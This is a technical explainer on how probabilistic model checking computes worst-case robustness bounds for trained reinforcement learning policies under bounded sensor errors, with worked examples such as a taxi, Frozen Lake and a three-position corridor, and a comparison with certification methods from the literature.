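# Robustness bounds for reinforcement learning policies computed by probabilistic model checking

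## How a model checker computes a probability for a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to earn more reward later. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action from the observed state and is now usually a neural network. Training alone doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave once deployed, especially when its sensors are slightly off. A robustness bound gives a limit on the effect of such sensor errors. If every observation is wrong by at most ε, the probability of a particular event, such as a collision or an empty fuel tank, changes by at most α.

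Simulated runs can only estimate such a change. A probabilistic model checker can compute the smallest α that makes the statement true, provided an engineer can describe the environment as a finite Markov model. This program takes a model with random behaviour and a formally stated requirement, and calculates the probability that the model meets the requirement. The robustness calculation uses most of the same methods as an easier calculation, in which the policy is fixed and its observations are correct.

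### The model and the policy

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. For every state s and every action a available in s, Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. These probabilities do not depend on what happened before s. Labels such as *collision* or *goal* mark the states in which those facts hold.

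In work on trained policies, a state is typically a vector of whole numbers called features. One environment in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, with ten features that include the fuel level and the number of finished jobs. Every action outside the gas station uses one unit of fuel. The tank is refilled to 10 when the taxi leaves the station, and the run ends if the tank is empty. Another environment, Frozen Lake, has a single feature, the agent's position on a 4 × 4 sheet of ice with four holes. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slides to one side.

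The policies are memoryless and deterministic, so a policy π always picks the same action π(s) in state s, regardless of the states visited earlier. A neural network defines such a policy by taking the state's features as input and outputting one number per action. The policy picks the action with the largest number. If that action is unavailable, COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to a model checker, substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. COOL-MC therefore verifies the network together with this substitution rule.

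Fixing the policy π removes all choices from the MDP. From state s, the next state follows the distribution for the action π(s). The result is the induced Markov chain, in which every event of interest has a single probability.

### Stating the event

A model checker takes events written in a formal notation, here probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Three PCTL properties are enough for most purposes, and *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines them over whole runs of the system.

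"Eventually collision", written F collision, holds for a run that passes through a collision state at any point. "No collision until goal", written ¬collision U goal, holds for a run that reaches the goal without a collision on the way. It does not hold if the robot hits an obstacle and then reaches the goal, or if the robot stands still forever. The third property, F≤100 collision, holds if a collision occurs within the first 100 steps.

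A model checker can test whether the probability of such a property meets a threshold, as in P≤0.01(F collision), or compute the probability itself, written P(F collision). Strictly speaking, PCTL has only the threshold form, but the model checkers support both. The computed probability is enough to check any threshold. For example, a policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82 meets a requirement of 0.8 but not one of 0.9. Computing robustness bounds requires the probability itself, because α measures a distance between two probabilities.

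The probability is also easier to interpret because it can be compared with the best that any policy can achieve. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Frozen Lake for 100,000 episodes and found that it falls into the water with probability 0.18. Gross computed that the slippery ice limits any policy to a 0.822 probability of reaching the goal, so even the best policy fails to reach it with probability 0.178.

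### A chain gives linear equations

Take the plain case, the probability of eventually reaching a set of target states. Let x(s) be that probability when the run starts in s. Target states have x(s) = 1. States from which no path leads to the target have x(s) = 0, and a search through the graph finds them without any arithmetic. For every other state, the probability is the average over the next states:

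x(s) = Σ Tr(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′

Each undecided state gives one linear equation. In matrix form the system is x = Ax + b, where A holds the probabilities of moving between undecided states and b holds the probabilities of reaching the target in one step. The system has exactly one solution, by a standard theorem that *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates.

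A small example adapted from *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the equations. It has an initial state I, two intermediate states T and B, a goal and a dead end. In I, action t stays in I with probability 0.9 and moves to T with probability 0.1, while action b moves to B. In T, the only action leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. In B, action t returns to I, while action b leads to the goal or the dead end with probability 0.5 each.

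Suppose the policy picks t in I and b in B. Then x(B) = 0.5, and x(T) = 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9. For the initial state, x(I) = 0.9 · x(I) + 0.1 · 0.9, so x(I) = 0.9. The long wait in I doesn't lower the probability.

The other two properties need only small changes. For "until", the states that break the first condition before the second is met get the value 0. For a deadline of 100 steps, the model checker gives target states the value 1 and all other states 0, then applies the right-hand side of the equation 100 times instead of solving a system.

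### When choices remain: Pmax and Pmin

Without a fixed policy, the event has a range of possible probabilities, and the model checker can compute the highest, Pmax, and the lowest, Pmin, over all ways of choosing the actions. An adversary who corrupts the agent's observations can make these choices instead of the agent, as in the worst-case robustness calculation.

The equations keep their shape but gain a maximum:

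x(s) = max over available actions a of Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

For Pmin a minimum takes its place. Because of the max or min the equations are no longer linear, and model checkers mostly solve them by value iteration. This method starts with 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, puts the results back in, and repeats. For Pmax in the example the first rounds give these values:

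| Round | I | T | B | Better action in I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | tie |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | b |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.5 | t |
| 4 | 0.576 | 0.9 | 0.54 | t |

The values in all three columns rise gradually towards 1. The policy that always picks t attains this limit, since a run that slips from T to B returns to I and starts again. Value iteration keeps getting closer to the answer but may never reach it, so the software stops at some precision. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives the default for the model checker Storm as 10⁻⁶.

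Row k of the table also gives the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. With a step limit, the best choice may depend on how many steps remain. In state I, the gamble through B is better with two steps left, but trying for T is better with three. Value iteration accounts for this automatically. Hartmanns and colleagues note that for "eventually" and "until" properties without a step limit, there is always a memoryless deterministic policy that attains Pmax and one that attains Pmin.

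The equations for Pmin can have more than one solution. In the example, picking b in I and t in B sends the run back and forth between the two states forever, so the lowest probability of reaching the goal is 0. But with the dead end's value set to 0, any common value between 0 and 0.5 for I and B satisfies the equations. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, that the true probabilities are the least solution. For Pmin, the solution becomes unique once the software has found the states with probability 0 and fixed their values at 0.

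### How COOL-MC builds the chain

COOL-MC takes three inputs: the trained network, a property, and the MDP written in PRISM, a common language for such models. It builds only the states that the policy can reach, instead of building the whole MDP and then removing the actions that the policy does not take. Starting at the initial state, it feeds the state's features to the network and reads off the action. It then adds the states that this action can lead to, along with their transition probabilities, and repeats the process for each new state. When no new states turn up, the induced chain is complete, and COOL-MC passes it to Storm, which solves the equations.

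How much this saves depends on the policy and the environment. Gross and colleagues report the following sizes, measured on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | States, full MDP | Transitions, full MDP | States, induced chain | Transitions, induced chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |
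| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 |

The trained taxi policy visits about 3% of the model's states. In collision avoidance, where an agent has to dodge two moving obstacles, the policy rules out hardly any states. Its chain on the 10 × 10 grid still has about one million, and there are one million ways to place three objects on 100 cells. However, the chain keeps only about a quarter of the transitions, which was enough of a reduction for Storm to check it after running out of memory on the full model. On the 12 × 12 grid, checking the chain failed too.

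Most of the time goes into building the chain, which requires one network query per reachable state. The 10 × 10 chain took 3,106 seconds to build and 226 to check. COOL-MC uses only the action the network outputs, so it works with any number of layers and any type of neuron, and the policy does not have to be simplified first. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also uses the induced chain to save computation, and recommends checking a trained policy this way when exhaustive analysis of the full MDP would take too much computation.

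### Wrong observations

So far the policy has received the true state. An observation perturbation breaks that link. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, describe it as a function δ that maps the true state s to a false one, δ(s), which the policy receives as its input. The perturbation is ε-bounded if

‖δ(s) − s‖∞ = maxᵢ |δ(s)ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε

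The expression on the left is the maximum norm, the largest change in any single feature. Since the features are whole numbers, ε is also a whole number. With ε = 1, a taxi in column 2 with 5 units of fuel may appear to be in column 1, 2 or 3 with 4, 5 or 6 units. Shifting every feature by one unit gives the same norm as shifting only one feature by one unit.

A false observation does not change the true state of the environment. If a taxi has 3 units of fuel but its gauge reads 4, the next action outside the station still leaves it with 2. The error affects only the choice of action, so the probability of moving from s to s′ becomes Tr(s, π(δ(s)), s′), where the policy π receives the false state δ(s) and the transition function Tr uses the true state s. The same formula covers incomplete sensors if a general observation function replaces δ, as *COOL-MC* (2026) does in a study of bridge maintenance.

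A one-unit error can matter because the policy chooses the action with the largest network output. If the two largest outputs are close, a slight change can reverse their order and so change the action. The action can also change when the outputs are far apart. Many networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z), and Gross shows how two such neurons form a switch. For a feature f and a whole number c, the difference relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c) is 0 when f is c − 1 and 1 when f is c. If a large weight connects that difference to one of the outputs, a single unit of fuel determines the action.

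Any useful policy has some sensitivity of this kind. A taxi that turns back for fuel when the tank is low and drives on when it is full must act differently at two neighbouring fuel levels, so a one-unit error in the observed level can change its action. Often the mistake is harmless, because the taxi refuels one step early or late and still finishes its jobs. But such an error can also determine whether an outcome occurs at all. Gross and colleagues give an example with a single feature x that ranges from 0 to 4, in which the policy never reaches x = 2 when its observations are correct. If an adversary adds 1 to the observation whenever x is 1, the action there changes and the probability of reaching x = 2 goes from 0 to 1.

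## The robustness statement: perturbations up to ε, a change of at most α

A robustness statement has to name the readings that can be wrong, the size of the error and the event at stake. Gross and colleagues combine these in a definition that they call bounded robustness. A policy π is (ε, α)-robust for a property φ if

|P*(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ α

P(φ) is the nominal probability, which the model checker computes from the induced Markov chain. P*(φ) is the worst-case probability that an adversary can produce by shifting observations by at most ε. The definition dates from a 2022 preprint, and Gross and colleagues kept it unchanged in the 2023 conference version.

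### What the definition fixes

A bound holds for one property at a time. In one taxi experiment, the adversary may shift a single feature, *done*, by one unit. As a result, the probability that the taxi finishes a job and then drives around forever with a passenger on board rises from 0 to 0.44, while the probability that it does so without a passenger stays at 0.

P* is either Pmax or Pmin, whichever gives the worst case for the property. For a bad outcome, such as F collision, the adversary tries to raise the probability, so P* is Pmax. For a good outcome, such as ¬collision U goal, the adversary tries to lower it, so P* is Pmin.

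In each state, the adversary chooses an observation from a perturbation set, which in this definition varies only one named feature. If that feature is fuel, the taxi's other nine features reach the policy unchanged. The set has at most 2ε + 1 members and always includes the true observation, so the adversary may also do nothing. It may interfere at any number of steps. Its perturbations can drive the run into states that the policy would otherwise never visit, and the definition covers those states too.

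Bounds for single features cannot be combined into a bound for errors in several features at once. A network may choose well when either the fuel or the column is off by one, but badly when both are. Allowing errors in all features cannot lower α and can raise it to 1, even if every single-feature α is 0. The joint perturbation set is also much larger. With ε = 1, ten features allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 observations in each state.

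The same ε can mean very different errors in different features. One unit of fuel is a tenth of a tank, but one unit in the passenger feature turns an empty taxi into an occupied one. This is a practical reason to compute a separate bound for each feature.

The last term, α, is a tolerance. An engineer can set it in advance, say at 0.05, and check whether the statement holds. Alternatively, the engineer can compute the smallest α that makes the statement true, which is |P* − P|.

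### Why a failed attack proves little

A quicker test is to run one known attack and see whether the probability moves. The usual choice is the gradient attack (FGSM), which replaces the observation s with

δ(s) = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

where J is the network's loss and ∇J(s) its gradient with respect to the observation. If this attack has no impact on the property, the policy has withstood one adversary. Gross and colleagues call this "a weak statement about robustness", because other attacks of the same size remain possible.

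If the run can reach 100 states and the adversary can choose among three readings in each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) fixed ways of choosing. The gradient attack tests only one of them. It shifts any feature it changes by the full ε, so with ε = 2 it never shifts a feature by 1. It also uses the direction that most increases the network's loss at the current step, which may not be the direction that makes a collision more likely fifty steps later.

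The difference can be large. In a stock-market environment, a gradient attack on the whole observation with ε = 1 left the probability of bankruptcy at 0, but the worst-case probability for one-unit errors in the selling price alone is 0.81. A model checker finds this value by solving the attack MDP, without listing the adversaries.

### How α grows with ε

An adversary with a larger ε can make every perturbation available to one with a smaller ε, so the smallest valid α never falls as ε rises. For each property and perturbed feature, plotting this α against ε gives a curve for the policy that starts at 0 and rises in steps, since ε is a whole number here. The curve becomes flat once ε covers the feature's whole range, if not earlier.

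The small example with states I, T and B shows how such a curve arises. Suppose the policy takes a single number as input, 3 in state I and 7 in state B. It picks action t if the number is 4 or less and action b if it is 5 or more. With correct readings, it picks t in I and b in B, and reaches the goal with probability 0.9. The reading in T doesn't matter, because T has only one action.

| ε | Possible actions in I | Possible actions in B | Pmin(F goal) | Pmax(F goal) | Largest fall | Largest rise |
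|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | t | b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | t, b | b | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 or more | t, b | t, b | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An error of 1 changes no action. At ε = 2, the reading in I can be 5, which makes the policy pick b and move to B with probability 1/2. At ε = 3, the reading in B can be 4, and the adversary can send the run back and forth between I and B forever. The adversary could also help by using the same errors to make the policy pick t in both states, which leads to the goal with probability 1.

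The last two columns give two one-sided bounds. If only a fall in the probability is harmful, the smallest α at ε = 3 is 0.9; if only a rise is, it is 0.1. The claim that the probability "changes by at most α" is two-sided, and its α is the larger of the two:

α = max(Pmax − P, P − Pmin)

The definition above is one-sided, because it sets P* to either Pmax or Pmin. One side is usually enough for a safety requirement, because sensor errors that make collisions rarer don't violate it. A two-sided bound requires calculating both Pmax and Pmin, and suits an engineer who wants to know how far to trust the nominal probability as a prediction.

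Curves for different features can cross, so the feature that is most dangerous at a small ε may not be the most dangerous at a larger ε. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one feature at a time for a policy that controls Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without errors, the policy earned a mean reward of 3,548 over 20 episodes.

| Constant error | Torso height | Torso angle | Torso angular velocity |
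|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,476 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,396 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 415 |

At 0.2 the error in height does by far the most damage, but at 0.4 the error in angular velocity does. An error in the torso's angle hardly matters at any of these sizes. The values in its column also fall and then rise, which a worst-case curve cannot do. They can do so because they are sampled means under one fixed error, and an error of 0.4 does not include an error of 0.3.

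### A small change can hide a high risk

α limits how far the probability can move, and says nothing about where it starts. If a policy collides with probability 0.95, sensor errors can add at most 0.05. It is therefore (ε, 0.05)-robust against a rise in collisions for every ε, however large. A policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.03 is (ε, 0.03)-robust against a fall for the same reason.

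A policy can also achieve α = 0 by ignoring its observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give an example with three states and two actions, in which an adversary can make any state look like any other. The best policy for correct observations earns a total reward of 100 from every starting state, but 0 under attack. A policy that tosses a coin in every state earns 50 from every starting state, while one that always takes the first action earns 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. Both of these policies lose nothing under attack, although they perform very differently.

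The worst-case probability is therefore the better figure for deciding whether to deploy a policy. A requirement such as "the collision probability stays below 0.15 despite sensor errors" depends only on Pmax, and a model checker can test it without knowing P. The size of the change is also hard to judge on its own. A rise of 0.01 makes little difference to a collision probability of 0.5 but multiplies one of 0.001 by eleven.

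The change α helps to find the cause of a problem. If a robot fails with probability 0.18 under correct observations and 0.19 in the worst case, a better sensor would help little. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.19, the sensor or the policy's sensitivity to it deserves attention. The same computation produces both α and P, so there is little reason to report only α.

### Certificates that the action stays the same

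Zhang and colleagues built their example to study a model they call the state-adversarial MDP. It is an ordinary MDP, except that in each state s an adversary picks the policy's observation from a perturbation set B(s). Bounded robustness uses the same setup, with the probability of a property in place of the reward.

For a fixed deterministic policy, the lowest expected reward V(s) that an adversary can force satisfies

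V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ Tr(s, π(ŝ), s′) · [R(s, π(ŝ), s′) + γV(s′)]

Here R is the reward for one step, and γ < 1 is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. This equation differs from the one for Pmin only in having rewards and a discount, and in taking the minimum over observations instead of actions. Without discounting, and with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of reaching the target.

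Solving the equation requires a known environment with a manageable number of states. Zhang and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and considered a "certified reward" impossible for most tasks because the environments were too complex, so they certified actions instead. They used a conservative calculation to bound the network's outputs over all observations within ε. If the chosen action has the largest output for every such observation, no permitted perturbation can change the action in that state.

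For their most robust Atari policies, they measured the share of actions that they could certify during 50 episodes, with ε = 1/255 of the brightness range of a pixel. They also attacked the policies with a stronger, 50-step version of the gradient attack:

| Game | Certified actions | Mean reward, no attack | Mean reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
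| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235.4 | 1,234.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

If no perturbation up to ε can change the policy's action in any state it reaches, the perturbed run follows the same Markov chain as the unperturbed one, so α = 0 for every property. For Pong and Freeway, the certificates establish that no action can change in the recorded episodes, but they do not cover states that those episodes missed.

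The guarantee fails as soon as one action is uncertified. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a single such failure can leave no guarantee about the total reward. In RoadRunner, however, more than half of the actions lacked a certificate and the attack did no damage. One attack cannot prove that the policy is robust, but the result suggests that many changes of action are harmless.

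The taxi's decision to refuel is such a case. No correct method can certify its actions on either side of the refuelling threshold for ε = 1, but if the taxi still finishes its jobs, α is 0. A bound on the property allows for harmless changes in action that an action certificate rules out.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss of reward when actions do change. The loss is at most a constant C times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, where

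C = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

For a deterministic policy, the change in action probabilities is either 0 or 1. With γ = 0.99, C is 19,802 times the largest one-step reward, but two total rewards can differ by at most 200 times that reward. So for such a policy the bound is informative only if no action changes.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, build the guarantee into the network. Their network is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, so if no feature changes by more than ε, no output does either. The best action's score can then fall by at most ε and the runner-up's can rise by at most ε, so the best action stays the same if its lead is more than 2ε. This lead can be calculated directly from the outputs. The design prevents the abrupt changes in output that large weights can cause in an ordinary network, but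 it cannot remove the difficulty at the taxi's refuelling threshold.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds the gap between a policy's normal and worst-case reward in state-adversarial MDPs. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses state-adversarial MDPs, with upper and lower limits on the network's outputs. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) find that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. Only three tools in their table analyse whole runs, and all three address safety rather than robustness to perturbed inputs. They also warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still violate a safety requirement over a long run, for instance because small permitted deviations can accumulate when actions are continuous.

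### Certificates on reward

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees about whole runs without a model of the environment. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before passing it to the policy. The noise makes the policy less sensitive to small differences, so an adversary's shift has a limited effect on the distribution of runs. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing to certify individual actions and to compute a lower bound on the total reward. Kumar and colleagues bound the total reward directly, so their guarantee allows actions to change where they have little effect on the reward, as in Pong when the ball is far from the paddle.

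Their theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about a run, which makes it the closest relative of an (ε, α) statement. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, write the bound for the event that the reward reaches a given threshold. If the event has probability at least p without an attack, then under attack

probability ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. B is the adversary's budget for the whole run: the square root of the sum of all squared shifts, over every feature and step. Suppose p is 0.9. A budget equal to σ leaves a guaranteed probability of 0.61, so α is 0.29. A budget of 2σ leaves 0.24, and α is 0.66.

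Because this budget covers the whole run, protecting against a sensor that is wrong at every step requires a lot of noise. A fuel gauge that is off by one unit at each of 100 steps uses a budget of √100 = 10. To keep the guarantee of 0.61, σ must also be 10, which is as large as a full tank. The bound is the worst case over all environments and policies with the same p. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case that attains it, but the true effect in a particular environment may be much smaller. A model checker computes the effect for the environment at hand, whereas the smoothing method needs only sample runs to estimate p at a chosen level of confidence.

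The certificate applies to the policy with the added noise, which may perform worse than the original. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65% for every method tested. The researchers therefore deployed the policy without noise and used the certificate only to check its smoothness. Wang and colleagues report that the certified reward drops rapidly to zero as the budget grows. They achieved up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods by training policies specifically for a larger certified budget.

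A bound on expected reward can miss a change in how often a particular event happens. A taxi might earn about the same on average while one kind of failure becomes rarer and a worse kind more common. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) partly addresses this by extending the optimisation method of *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to a measure that also penalises variation in the reward. Training policies to avoid risk generally raised their certified bounds, especially for large budgets, until the policies became too cautious. The result is still a bound on one overall score, whereas a PCTL property can specify the failure of interest.

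Some definitions similar to (ε, α)-robustness use the letters differently. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), δ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the accepted loss of expected reward. A random perturbation may cause a larger loss with probability at most β. The paper also defines a version that must hold for every perturbation, but describes it as too restrictive in practice.

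The term "bounded robustness" has a second meaning. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) call a policy κ-robust if noisy observations reduce its expected reward by at most κ. They later put "bounded robustness" in the title of the work. Their noise is random rather than chosen by an adversary, and it follows one fixed distribution in each state. A harmful but rare misreading therefore affects the expected reward only in proportion to how often it occurs. An adversary can choose that misreading every time, so a policy with a small κ may still have an α close to 1 for errors of the same size.

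## Computing the worst case over all permitted perturbations

The smallest valid α depends on the worst-case probability, and there are far too many attacks to find that probability by trying each one. But a false reading affects the run only through the action the policy then picks, and each state has few actions. The model checker can therefore treat the adversary's options as the actions of an ordinary MDP and solve it for Pmax or Pmin.

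### From readings to actions

Let B(s) again be the perturbation set in state s. An attack map δ picks one reading δ(s) from B(s) for each state. Gross and colleagues compute the worst case over all attack maps as follows:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. List the readings in B(s) for the current state s.
3. Give each reading to the policy and collect the distinct actions that it picks.
4. For each of these actions, add the states that it can lead to from the true state s, with their probabilities.
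5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new state until no new ones turn up.
6. Solve the resulting model for Pmax or Pmin, and take the difference from the nominal probability.

Step 3 produces the set

Ω(s) = { π(o) : o ∈ B(s) }

Gross and colleagues call Ω a permissive policy because it allows several actions in a state where π picks only one. Restricting the environment's MDP to the actions in Ω gives the attack MDP. The attack MDP contains the whole induced Markov chain, since the correct reading is always in B(s). It can also contain states that the policy reaches only when its readings are perturbed.

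Permissive policies were originally meant to help a controller cope if an action unexpectedly became unavailable. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) computes sets of actions from which a controller can choose freely without violating its requirement. In one example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. It may start by going south, for an average total of 3.5 moves, or east, for an average total of 5. Finding the most permissive sets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A robustness calculation avoids this difficulty because the network and the sensor error already determine the sets.

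A permissive policy can also describe a coarse sensor. *COOL-MC* gives the example of a taxi whose gauge cannot distinguish between fuel levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the permissive policy allows every action the network would pick at any of the three. The grouping is fixed, so this gauge never confuses levels 7 and 8, whereas a gauge with an error of up to one unit could.

A false reading may also lead the policy to pick an action that is unavailable in the true state. Gross and colleagues leave such actions out of Ω(s). COOL-MC, however, normally substitutes an available action, which the policy may not choose under any permitted reading. If the deployed system makes the same substitution, Ω(s) has to include the substitute, or the computed α may be too small. The problem doesn't arise if every action is available in every state. COOL-MC's documentation recommends building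 models this way where possible, to improve training.

### A corridor with three positions

A robot starts at position 1 of a corridor and has to reach the goal at position 4. At each position it moves either carefully or fast. It then either crashes, which ends the run, or advances by one position.

| Position | Crash probability if careful | Crash probability if fast | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|
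| 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | careful |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | careful |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | fast |

With correct readings, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.99 · 0.99 · 0.98, so the nominal crash probability is 0.0395.

Now suppose that the position sensor can be off by one, but never shows a number below 1 or above 3. Position 1 can then read as 1 or 2, position 2 as 1, 2 or 3, and position 3 as 2 or 3. At position 1 the policy is careful for both readings, so the adversary has no influence there. At positions 2 and 3 the adversary can bring about either action. There are 2 · 3 · 2 = 12 attack maps, but they produce only four different behaviours:

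| Action at 2 | Action at 3 | Number of attack maps | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 4 | 0.0297 |
| careful | fast | 4 | 0.0395 |
| fast | careful | 2 | 0.2159 |
| fast | fast | 2 | 0.2238 |

The model checker gets the highest value without listing the behaviours. Let x(s) be the highest crash probability from position s. Working back from the goal gives

x(3) = max(0.01, 0.02) = 0.02

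x(2) = max(0.01 + 0.99 · 0.02, 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.02) = max(0.0298, 0.216) = 0.216

x(1) = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.216 = 0.2238

Pmax is 0.2238 and the impact is 0.1843. At ε = 1, the policy therefore meets a tolerance of α = 0.19 but not α = 0.18.

The worst attack uses only one false reading, making position 2 look like position 3. The adversary does best to leave the reading at position 3 alone, because a false reading of 2 would make the robot careful where it normally takes a small risk. An attack that changed the action wherever it could would raise the crash probability only to 0.2159. Pmin is 0.0297, slightly below the nominal probability, so some sensor errors make this robot safer.

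At ε = 2, the adversary can make any position look like any other, which gives 27 attack maps and eight behaviours. It can now make the robot go fast at position 1 as well, so x(1) becomes 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.216 = 0.4512, and the impact rises to 0.4117. Pmin stays at 0.0297 because moving carefully everywhere is the robot's safest behaviour.

### Why the result is exact

The attack MDP contains actions in which the adversary chooses readings. The result is exact only if substituting these actions removes no possible behaviour and adds no impossible behaviour.

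Under any attack map δ, the policy in state s picks π(δ(s)), which is in Ω(s) by definition. Choosing that action in every state of the attack MDP gives exactly the Markov chain that the perturbed run follows. Conversely, if a rule σ chooses one action from Ω(s) in each state s, then at least one permitted reading produces σ(s), by the definition of Ω(s). Setting δ(s) to such a reading gives π(δ(s)) = σ(s), so the perturbed run again follows the same chain. Attack maps and these rules therefore produce the same set of chains, and so the same highest and lowest probabilities.

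An adversary could remember the run so far, choose readings at random, or give different readings on two visits to the same state. For an event of the form "eventually target", induction over the number of steps shows that none of this gives it an advantage over using a fixed map from states to readings.

Let x_k(s) be the value for state s after k rounds of value iteration for Pmax, starting from 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere. The claim is that with k steps left, no adversary can make the run reach the target from s with a probability above x_k(s), whatever has happened before. With no steps left, this is obvious. Suppose that it holds for k − 1 steps, and that s is not a target state. Whatever reading the adversary gives, the policy responds with some action a in Ω(s), because it has no memory of its own. The next state s′ follows Tr(s, a, s′), and from there the probability is at most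 x_{k−1}(s′). The total is therefore at most

Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′) ≤ x_k(s)

because x_k(s) is the maximum of this sum over all actions in Ω(s). If the adversary tosses a coin, the result is an average of such sums, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

As k grows, the probability of reaching the target within k steps approaches the probability of ever reaching it, and x_k(s) approaches Pmax, so no adversary can exceed Pmax. Some fixed choice of actions attains Pmax, and by the first half of the argument an attack map does too. The proof for Pmin is the same, except that a minimum replaces the maximum and the inequality is reversed. Dräger and colleagues use the same fact in their setting, where an opponent with memory can violate a reachability requirement only if one without memory can.

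The result also holds for "until" properties. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues change every state that breaks the first condition so that a run can never leave it. After this change, the probability of "no collision until goal" is the probability of reaching the goal. The lowest probability of "always safe" is 1 minus the highest probability of eventually being unsafe, so this property needs no new method either.

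Researchers who study rewards use the same reduction. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best attack on a fixed policy is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP, in which the adversary's action is the false state it shows the agent. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward, and the penalty for a reading outside B(s) is so large that the optimal adversary never uses one. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such a model a meta-MDP and proves that its optimal value is the most an attacker can gain by attacking the policy. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses one such MDP for an adversary that maximises the cost of safety violations, and another for an adversary that maximises the agent's reward, which makes the attack harder to notice.

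In Zhang and colleagues' MDP, the adversary has one choice per reading, whereas the attack MDP has one per distinct action. Merging readings by action is correct only if the policy is deterministic. The coin-tossing policy in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example earns 50 even under attack, but a permissive policy that listed both actions would let the adversary choose between them instead of the coin, and the computed worst case would be 0. For a randomised policy, the model needs one choice for each distinct distribution over actions. A reading o then moves the run from s to s′ with probability Σ π(a | o) · Tr(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

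### Extracting the worst attack

Solving the attack MDP also yields the attack itself. The solver finds the action that attains the optimum in each state, and the program that builds the model can store a reading that makes the policy choose each action. Combining these results gives a lookup table from true states to false readings. Gross and colleagues point out that an adversary could use this table against the deployed policy, looking up the false reading as soon as it observes the state.

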